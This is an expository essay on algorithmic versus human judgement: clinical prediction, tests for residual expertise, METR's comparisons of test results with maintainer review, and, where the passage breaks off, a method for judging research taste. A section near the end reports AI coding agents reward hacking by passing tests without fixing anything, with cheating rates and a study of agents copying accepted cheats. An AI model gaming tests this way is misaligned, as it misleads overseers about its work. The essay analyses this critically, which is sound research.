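In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning the facts in a person's file into a forecast. Grove and Meehl call these the clinical and mechanical methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone makes the forecast by thinking about the case, perhaps after talking to colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure such as an equation produces it. The dispute is about how to combine the evidence, whoever collected it, since an equation can include an interviewer's impressions as ratings.

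Meehl had only about 20 comparisons to review. Grove and Meehl later had 136, and the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the studies and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The two methods often did about equally well. Clinicians did better in no more than 5% of studies, according to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

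Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a typical case. In 1969 the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students whom the department had admitted in the preceding years. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only exam scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the students, because the committee had slightly changed its rating scale.)

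A dean who heard about such results told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between students, while a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4%. He also wondered why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. His question applies to any judge who feels sure of spotting wisdom in young people.

### A formula that imitates the judge

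The Oregon formula was fitted to the later ratings, which served as its outcome record. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked what could be done without such a record. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire.

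For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologist and the weighted sum against the diagnoses, and the weighted sum was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When he fitted each weighted sum to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

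The formula is more accurate than the psychologist it copies because, Goldberg argues, a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and interruptions affect the ratings, so a psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday and Friday. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient and can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the psychologist's general policy and leaves out the fluctuations.

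It also leaves out any insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something special when they occur together. Whether the copy wins depends on which loss is larger, and Goldberg set this out in an equation:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums, and C is the correlation between their prediction errors. The imitation is the second sum alone, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ.

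For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which gives the imitation an accuracy of 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so the psychologists' departures from their own formulas lowered their accuracy by about 0.07. C was 0.08, so the departures also contained some real insight, which added back a little under 0.05. The average psychologist's final accuracy was 0.28. The psychologists who believed they saw more in a profile than a sum of scores were therefore right, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that insight.

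Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical imitation. A formula imitating the average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had presumably already removed most of the random error, leaving little for the formula to remove.

This bears on Leong's original idea of training an AI to imitate people whom its builders consider wise. The AI may judge better than those people, provided that their mistakes are random. But Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception, a formula built from their judgements will reproduce it.

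### What the experts supplied

Dawes accepted that imitations beat judges but doubted that they did so by capturing the judges' policy. He reasoned that if the policy was valuable, weights taken from a judge should do better than weights chosen without one. He and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several tasks. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting all the variables equally, after putting them on a common scale.

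| Task | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from questionnaire scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

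The figures are average correlations with the true answer. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either, because the exact weights matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. Consistency is still part of the explanation, since a formula with random weights is as consistent as any other. But the table is not evidence that experts use a finely tuned set of weights.

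Experts did supply the choice of variables. According to Dawes and Corrigan, the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". Dawes predicted how happy couples were with his own formula, how often they made love minus how often they fought. In one study, only two of 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026) points out in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that choosing those two variables already took some expertise, since Dawes could have tried something irrelevant, such as rainfall in Nigeria.

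In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but when the researcher put the coded features into a formula, it did predict survival. In terms of the three-part distinction, the doctors supplied good input signals but combined them badly.

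Dawes thought the method could also help where no outcome record exists, which makes it more relevant to judging wisdom. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and opponents said the new bullets were outlawed dum-dums. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that experts rated more effective and less harmful than the one in use, and the city council adopted it.

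All but eight bullets were worse than some rival on both effectiveness and harm, so any weights would have led to one of those eight. The evidence that the procedure succeeded is also limited to the experts' ratings and the council's agreement. Still, the procedure turned a quarrel over each side's favourite bullet into questions that somebody could answer. It worked because people could list the properties that mattered, and a defender of tacit judgement would say that they can't do this for wisdom.

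A larger gap in this literature concerns information that the formula doesn't use. Dawes said he knew of no study in which clinicians beat a formula "when both are based on the same codable input variables". A psychologist reading a sheet of 11 scores has only those scores to go on, but a doctor can also look at the patient and ask questions.

### Knowing more and predicting worse

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from this gap. (The second author is Loren Laine, a physician at Yale, and not the essayist Rudolf Laine.) They show with a small model how an expert can predict worse than an algorithm and still know something that the algorithm lacks. Suppose that the outcome Y depends on two things and some noise:

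Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm has only X, which is on file, and uses it precisely. The expert can see U as well but is crude. She notes only whether each quantity is above or below zero, and she has her off days:

expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

If X varies a good deal, the algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, because it distinguishes a slightly high X from a very high one. But the expert's forecast still contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X. A second expert who ignored U and relied only on sign(X) might also be less accurate than the algorithm. A hospital could replace this second expert with the algorithm without losing anything, but replacing the first would lose the information about U. Counting each expert's mistakes doesn't show which of them uses U.

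The researchers therefore test a different hypothesis:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Ŷ is the expert's verdict, X is everything on file, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The formula means that once X is known, the expert's verdict does not help predict the outcome. If the data are inconsistent with this, the expert is using information that is not in X.

Their procedure for testing it, ExpertTest, needs no model of how the expert thinks:

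1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes among these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two verdicts, so that each patient gets the other's. Leave the features and the outcomes alone.
4. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data.
5. Repeat the shuffling many times, and work out how often the shuffled verdicts have fewer mistakes than the real ones. Decide ties by a coin toss. Call the resulting fraction τ.

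If the expert used no information beyond the file, chance would determine which of two patients with identical files got which verdict. The real verdicts would then be as likely as any other arrangement, so they should do no better than the shuffled ones. A very small τ means that the real verdicts did much better.

Suppose there are five pairs, and the two patients in each pair look identical on file. In every pair one patient turns out to need the hospital and the other doesn't, and the doctor admitted the right one all five times. Each swap would create two mistakes, one patient wrongly admitted and one wrongly sent home. A shuffle leaves all five pairs unchanged with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the shuffled data then tie with the real data. Every other shuffle produces more mistakes. Each tie counts as half, so over many shuffles τ comes to 1/64, or about 0.016.

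Five correct choices are already fairly strong evidence, but a single mistake would make the result unconvincing. If the doctor had been right in four pairs and wrong in one, a shuffle would score higher than her 1 time in 32 and tie with her 5 times in 32, giving a τ of about 0.11.

In practice few patients are exactly alike, and pairing patients who are merely similar introduces an error. The doctor may have treated them differently because of a difference that is on file. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often the test will give a false alarm when the expert really has nothing extra:

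P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen cut-off, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. ε is the largest amount by which the fair chance of a swap in any pair differs from one half. If the two members of every pair are identical, ε is zero and the middle term disappears. More pairs make the test more sensitive, but the extra pairs tend to be less well matched, which weakens the guarantee.

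### The bleeding patients

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the gut. The doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. A camera examination would usually show the source of the bleeding, but it is invasive and expensive, especially at short notice.

Guidelines recommend assessing patients with bleeding in the upper gut using a checklist called the Glasgow-Blatchford score. It uses nine facts: two blood measurements, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and the patient's sex. The total runs from 0 to 23, and according to the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

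Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
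|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

In the second column, where the doctors score poorly, an unnecessary night in hospital counts as much as sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously. The rule with the best overall accuracy would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and no hospital would adopt it. Compared with the doctors, the rule "above 2" would have spared roughly 400 people an unnecessary admission but sent home roughly 30 more who needed to stay. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with "above 0", which catches the same 99%. The doctors did slightly better than that rule because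 they sent home more of the people who could safely leave.

The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In all but 44 pairs, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed nothing, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent home the one who didn't. In the other two they did the reverse. If the doctors had relied only on the nine facts, this would be like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The value of τ was below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, the count was five pairs to one, and τ was 0.061.

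The result doesn't depend on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, because every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each kind. It also holds when the researchers pair patients by their total score instead of the nine separate facts. So no algorithm using only these nine facts could reproduce everything the doctors were using.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the doctor's decision can affect the outcome. Suppose a doctor sees two equally ill patients, admits one and sends the other home. If a specialist stops the first patient's bleeding on the ward and the second patient's bleeding stops by itself, both decisions count as correct, and the doctor gets credit for telling apart two patients who did not differ. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is much reduced in their data because specialists rather than emergency doctors usually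 decide on the procedures, and because the researchers could see who came back. But specialists can only treat patients who are in the hospital, so the emergency doctor's decision still affects who gets treated. The records also miss patients who returned to a different hospital system, which again makes the decisions to send people home look better than they were. I would be surprised if these effects explained all of a count as lopsided as 42 to 2, but they do bias the result towards the finding.

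### Missing from the file

The researchers suggest that the doctors may have known which patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and a patient who has seldom seen a doctor may have no record of taking them, but an emergency doctor can ask.

The answer to that question is not tacit. The test detects information that is missing from the recorded features, but it does not show that the information could never be recorded. Researchers could add the use of blood thinners to the file as a tenth fact and run the test again. If the doctors' advantage disappeared, that fact would explain it; otherwise, the researchers could add whatever the doctors mentioned next. The neonatal nurses named dozens of cues once someone asked them about a single case, which gives some reason to expect that such a list would explain much of the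 doctors' advantage. Only an advantage that survived many rounds of this would be good evidence for the tacit-judgement argument, and Alur and colleagues did not go on to look for one.

The procedure works well with nine simple facts because many patients share the same ones. It would be useless for X-rays or essays, since no two are alike. In a sequel, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that look the same to every algorithm in some chosen class. A group of cases S counts as indistinguishable in this sense if, for every algorithm f in the class,

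|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the algorithm's forecasts and the outcomes rise and fall together within the group. If it is close to zero for every available algorithm, none of them helps much in telling these cases apart. If a doctor's verdicts still correlate with the outcomes within the group, the doctor is adding information the algorithms lack. One can then fit a simple formula that uses the doctor's verdict in this group and ignores it elsewhere.

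The doctors were no better on average than the algorithms at diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. But the researchers could identify in advance nearly 30% of patients for whom the doctors' judgement improved the prediction. The doctors may have had information that was not in the image, or the image may have contained a pattern that the algorithms had too little data or computing power to learn. If the advantage came from such a pattern, it is likely to shrink as algorithms improve. For example, an expert who could improve on a nine-item checklist in 2018 may be unable to improve on a network that reads the whole medical record.

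### When extra knowledge changes nothing

Nidhish Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) objected in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that such tests measure the wrong thing. (The Shah of the 2024 paper is Devavrat Shah.) A hospital consults a doctor to decide what to do. If the doctor's opinion makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change the treatment, the hospital has gained nothing from asking.

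Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.30. A doctor will examine the patient, and her opinion will move the probability to 0.45 or 0.15, with equal chance. Her opinion is informative because it separates patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. But if the rule is to treat only when the probability is above 0.5, the patient goes untreated either way, so her opinion has no value for that decision.

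Now suppose that treating a sick patient earns 5 points, leaving a healthy one alone earns 1, and mistakes earn 0. If the probability that the patient is sick is p, treating is worth 5p on average and not treating is worth 1 − p, so treating is better when p is above 1/6. Based on the model's probability of 0.30 alone, treating is the better choice. It remains so if the doctor raises the probability to 0.45. If she lowers it to 0.15, treating is worth 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 and not treating is worth 0.85, so her opinion changes the decision and gains 0.10 points. This happens half the time, so consulting her is worth 0.05 points on average.

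Shah and colleagues call this quantity boundary regret. For a case x and a human opinion h, they define it as

BR(x, h) = V(b′) − r·b′

Here b′ is the set of probabilities after hearing the opinion, V(b′) is the average reward the best action would then bring, and r·b′ is the average reward from sticking with the action the model alone would have chosen. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over the opinions the person might give. The proof relies on the rule that the revised probabilities must average to the original one, as 0.45 and 0.15 average to 0.30. The value is above zero only if at least one possible opinion would make a different action better. This is a form of an older result in the theory of information, and their contribution is to turn it into a score for individual cases and experts.

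The researchers tried the score on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Five radiologists had each looked for five conditions, which gives 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. For each pair, the researchers combined the radiologist's opinion with the output of a neural network that had analysed the same image. They then tested, under three reward schemes, whether the opinion improved the forecast most on the same images where it was most valuable for the decision.

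| Reward for a correct positive | Reward for a correct negative | Treat if the probability is above | Average correlation between improved forecasts and decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +0.477 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | −0.051 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | −0.112 |

Only the rewards changed between schemes; the radiologists, images and network stayed the same. In the first scheme, the correlation was positive for all 25 pairs. In the third, the network rarely gave a probability near 5/6, so a radiologist's opinion could seldom move the probability across that threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's opinion had no decision value on any image, and the figure of −0.112 comes from the other seven. Even among the images on which radiologist and network disagreed most, the opinion had no decision value for about 97%.

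The drop from the first row to the others matters more than the minus signs. When the researchers repeated the analysis with six versions of the network and eight radiologists, the three correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the middle one changed sign. The experiment also had no later diagnosis to check against, so it used a majority vote of other radiologists as the correct answer. A radiologist who was right when most of the others were wrong would have been counted as mistaken.

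Suppose radiologists have time to review only a tenth of the images. With equal rewards, choosing the images by expected boundary regret gained 0.088 points per image over having no review, and choosing those closest to the threshold gained 0.074. Choosing the images on which the radiologist would probably add most information gained only 0.046, hardly more than the 0.039 from picking at random. Anyone who asks people to check an AI evaluator's verdicts also has to choose which cases to send them, and the cases where people would add most information are often not those where their review helps most.

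All this requires somebody to set the rewards first. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the rewards are wrong. They chose a tenth of the images using the equal rewards, when a correct positive was really worth five times as much, and none of the images they chose were ones they should have picked. In medicine, people can at least argue about how bad it is to miss a disease, but deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be is a large part of judging whether advice is wise.

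The reply limits what one can conclude from the bleeding study but doesn't refute it. Alur and colleagues had presented their test as a first step that shows whether people have something to add but leaves open how to use it. The doctors' verdicts in their data were also decisions about what to do with each patient. In the 42 pairs, a rule based on the score would have treated both patients alike, while the doctors sent one of them home. How much this was worth depends on the cost of a hospital bed and the harm from a missed bleed, and neither group of researchers has worked that out for these patients.

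Boundary regret also assumes a fixed list of actions. A doctor who has talked to a patient may propose something not on the list, such as going home tonight with a relative and coming back in the morning for the camera examination. The calculation gives her no credit for that, although people often call advice wise because it offers a third option.

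## Software tests compared with maintainers' judgement

Software projects already have a program test a piece of work and an experienced person read the same work and decide whether to accept it. Researchers can therefore count how often work passes the tests but an expert would reject it, and the experts can usually explain why.

Anyone can read the code of an open-source project. Someone reports a problem, called an issue, and someone else proposes a change, called a patch or pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the patch into the code or asks for changes. Many patches now come from coding agents, AI systems that read and edit code on their own.

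### What tests check and what maintainers check

For some time the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular projects in the Python language. Its builders collected patches that maintainers had merged and that also changed the project's own tests. The scoring works like this:

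1. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it.
2. It writes a patch without seeing the tests that came with the human fix.
3. A program runs those tests. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass, and others passed all along and should still do so.
4. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

Maintainers care about test results too, but they have to live with the code for years. They consider whether the next contributor can read it, whether it fits the way the rest of the project works, and how much trouble it will cause when something else changes. They also decide whether the project should have the change at all, since a feature can work perfectly and still not be worth the upkeep.

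One task from a study described below asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats an emoji as one character, even when the computer stores it as several. The human programmer's version steps through the text and stops at the end of the requested piece. The agent's version adds three input checks and a helper function that lists every character break in the text before cutting anything. If both versions return the same characters, they get the same mark on a test that compares outputs, but a maintainer might well prefer the human's shorter version.

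### METR's two comparisons

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether a maintainer could merge it. The researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four.

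The sample was tiny, the reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR (2026) addressed the first two problems in a larger study. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues, mostly patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

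METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. To find out how consistent maintainers are, it also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The tests seem to reject good patches less often than they accept bad ones. Maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. However, OpenAI has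 warned that such tests can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change and not every valid solution.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had passed the tests and satisfied a maintainer once before. This may be partly because the reviewers were reading old issues without the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. But when METR counted every patch above that 80% mark as a success, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests, so small details don't fully explain the difference between tests and maintainers. Even so, a single maintainer's verdict is a rather noisy standard for judging a model's work.

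METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. However, maintainers may have recognised some human patches as already in the project and been more inclined to accept them, which would raise the human baseline and make the agents look worse.

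The models are also more than a year old, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark from Cognition. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its tasks from their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there. Cognition reported that even the most capable models of the time struggled with the benchmark. The company sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its result is consistent with METR's.

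### Which objections could become automatic checks

In the 2025 study, METR's researchers recorded every kind of fault they found in each patch. The four patches that passed the tests had 13 faults between them.

| Fault | Test-passing patches with this fault | Could a program catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few new tests | 4 of 4 | Largely: tools already measure which lines of code the tests run |
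| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 of 4 | Partly: a program can find a gap more easily than a bad explanation |
| Formatting and similar errors | 3 of 4 | Yes: many projects run such checks on every patch |
| Other problems of quality, such as wordy or fragile code | 2 of 4 | Only in part |
| The code does not do its main job | 1 of 4 | Yes, once somebody has thought of the case that fails |

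At least seven of the 13 faults, the missing tests and the formatting errors, are of a kind that existing tools can largely detect. This supports the measurability argument, since noticing that a patch has no tests doesn't take an expert's intuition. But two of the four patches had quality problems that no such tool would reliably find, and these would have kept them out of the project even if everything else had been fixed. Four patches are too few to estimate the general proportions. Passing the tests was also a poor guide to whether a patch had the other faults. Each of the first four faults in the table appeared in between 64% and 91% of the 11 patches that failed the tests, which is not obviously worse than among the patches that passed.

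For each rejection in the 2026 study, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. This points to a weakness in the tests, because their purpose is to check whether code works.

Comparing software tests with maintainers' judgement doesn't help the tacit-judgement argument much. A maintainer who finds that a patch fails on empty files can explain the problem to anyone and write a test for it in a few minutes. But the maintainer could not have listed beforehand every way a patch might go wrong. Chick sexers had a rule that nobody had put into words, whereas the maintainer may have no rule until a particular patch makes one necessary.

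Some of the objections to quality are probably of this type too. The category included breaches of a project's written standards, and because the usual automatic checks were switched off, the maintainers had to spot some problems that a program would normally flag. Other objections, such as that a fix is in the wrong part of the program, depend on knowing the whole design and how it is meant to develop. These come closest to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, though even here the maintainers wrote comments explaining their objections.

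FrontierCode shows how much of their judgement maintainers can specify when paid to do so. They spent more than 40 hours on each task, and the resulting grading combines tests with weighted written criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that the graders treat as essential. This process makes a lot of tacit judgement explicit, but maintainers have to write new criteria for each task.

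Neither of METR's studies could test the most basic judgement, which is whether to make a change at all. Each task came from work that somebody had already decided was worth doing, and in SWE-bench Verified a maintainer had merged a fix for every issue. An agent could therefore never earn credit for saying that the project would be better off without the change. Of all the parts of a maintainer's job, this judgement most resembles wisdom in Cotton-Barratt's sense, because building a good feature that nobody needs is a small case of following a clever plan after forgetting its purpose.

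### When the tests become the target

So far the tests have looked like a useful but incomplete proxy for good code. Such a proxy can get worse once people rely on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, but people usually quote a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In ordinary work, a programmer tries to fix the bug and the tests pass as a result, so test scores rise and fall with quality. If somebody instead generates many patches and keeps the one with the highest score, anything that raises the score helps a patch get selected, including things unrelated to quality.

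Suppose a project has 20 tests and an agent's attempts come in three kinds. The numbers are invented.

- 60% are sound. They pass 18 tests, because the other two insist on details of one particular solution.
- 38% are honest but flawed, and pass 12.
- 2% exploit a weakness in the tests. They pass all 20 and fix nothing.

For a single attempt the score is a good guide, since it separates sound patches from flawed ones and misleads only one time in fifty. Now let the agent make n independent attempts and keep the one that passes most tests. An exploit wins whenever there is at least one among them. A sound patch wins if there are no exploits and at least one sound attempt:

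P(exploit wins) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

P(sound patch wins) = 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ

| Attempts | Average score of the winner, out of 20 | Winner is sound | Winner is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 60% | 2% |
| 4 | 18.0 | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 18.4 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 19.3 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 19.7 | 13% | 87% |

Selecting from four attempts raises the chance of getting a sound patch from 60% to 90%. Beyond four, selecting from more attempts lowers that chance while the average score keeps rising, so someone who looked only at the scores would think the agent was still improving.

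Training can make this worse, because reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring attempts more common. An exploit that first appears in 2% of attempts may therefore become more frequent. METR similarly warned in 2025 that optimising agents for automatic scores might increase cheating without making them more useful.

Real agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further figures from the same tests: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are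 wide enough that the order of the better models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even the lowest of these rates would matter when selecting from many attempts. If 0.8% of the attempts in the example were exploits, an exploit would be selected about a third of the time when the agent made 50 attempts. Gray Swan's scenarios differ from this example, and a real exploit doesn't always get the top score, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

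The rate also depends on what agents believe will be accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

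A maintainer who read the winning patch in the example would probably notice that it fixed nothing. But the maintainer's approval is also a proxy for quality. If developers trained agents on approval instead of test scores, they would select for patches that look good to a busy reviewer, and some of those would have flaws that the reviewer tends to miss.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the problem is much wider than software. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

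METR's results from November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), fit this pattern. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task fairly close to evaluating wisdom.

These are good reasons to believe that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing requires measurements from more than one date. In the maintainers' study, which has such measurements, METR found that the models' test scores had risen 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that the gap is growing. METR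 itself treats the trend as weak evidence.

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and that verifiability is a matter of degree. Code supports at least the second point. A single patch can contain a formatting error that a program finds in a moment, a functional error that may need a new test to detect, and a bad design that may take years to become apparent.

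Another reply is that maintainers' past decisions are themselves data. A large project has a long public history of patches that maintainers accepted, rejected or sent back, often with comments. Developers could train an AI evaluator on this history without asking anyone to state a rule. Most of the inputs it would need are available too, since METR notes that all communication in the two projects it studied in 2025 happens in public. Goldberg's study of psychologists gives some reason to expect that such an evaluator could be more consistent than the people it learned from. There is plenty of room for improvement, since maintainers turn down a third of previously merged patches.

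Maintainers' past decisions are limited as training data because people wrote most of the older patches, and few of them were trying to fool anybody. An evaluator might learn cues that work for human patches but fail for patches from an agent trained to satisfy it. Builders would have to keep adding maintainers' new decisions about agents' patches to the training data. METR points out that standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. Some habits that help human readers might then matter less.

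The larger difficulty is that a merge decision records a maintainer's judgement, not how the patch turned out. After a project merges a patch, it can see whether the patch caused bugs or had to be removed, and an evaluator could learn from that too. But a maintainer who rejects a patch because it would be a nuisance to maintain is making a forecast, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right because the project never uses the patch.

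## Predicting which research will matter

Research is a better place than patch review to test whether a machine can acquire an expert's foresight. Citations show whether other researchers used a published paper, but nobody learns how a rejected patch would have turned out. Researchers call this foresight taste. It is a standard example of tacit judgement, and Laine counts it as wisdom. A system could be good at judging other people's ideas without having good ideas of its own, or the reverse.

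### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to pick which of two papers other researchers would cite more. They called it Scientific Judge and built it like this:

1. They collected 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024, with their citation counts.
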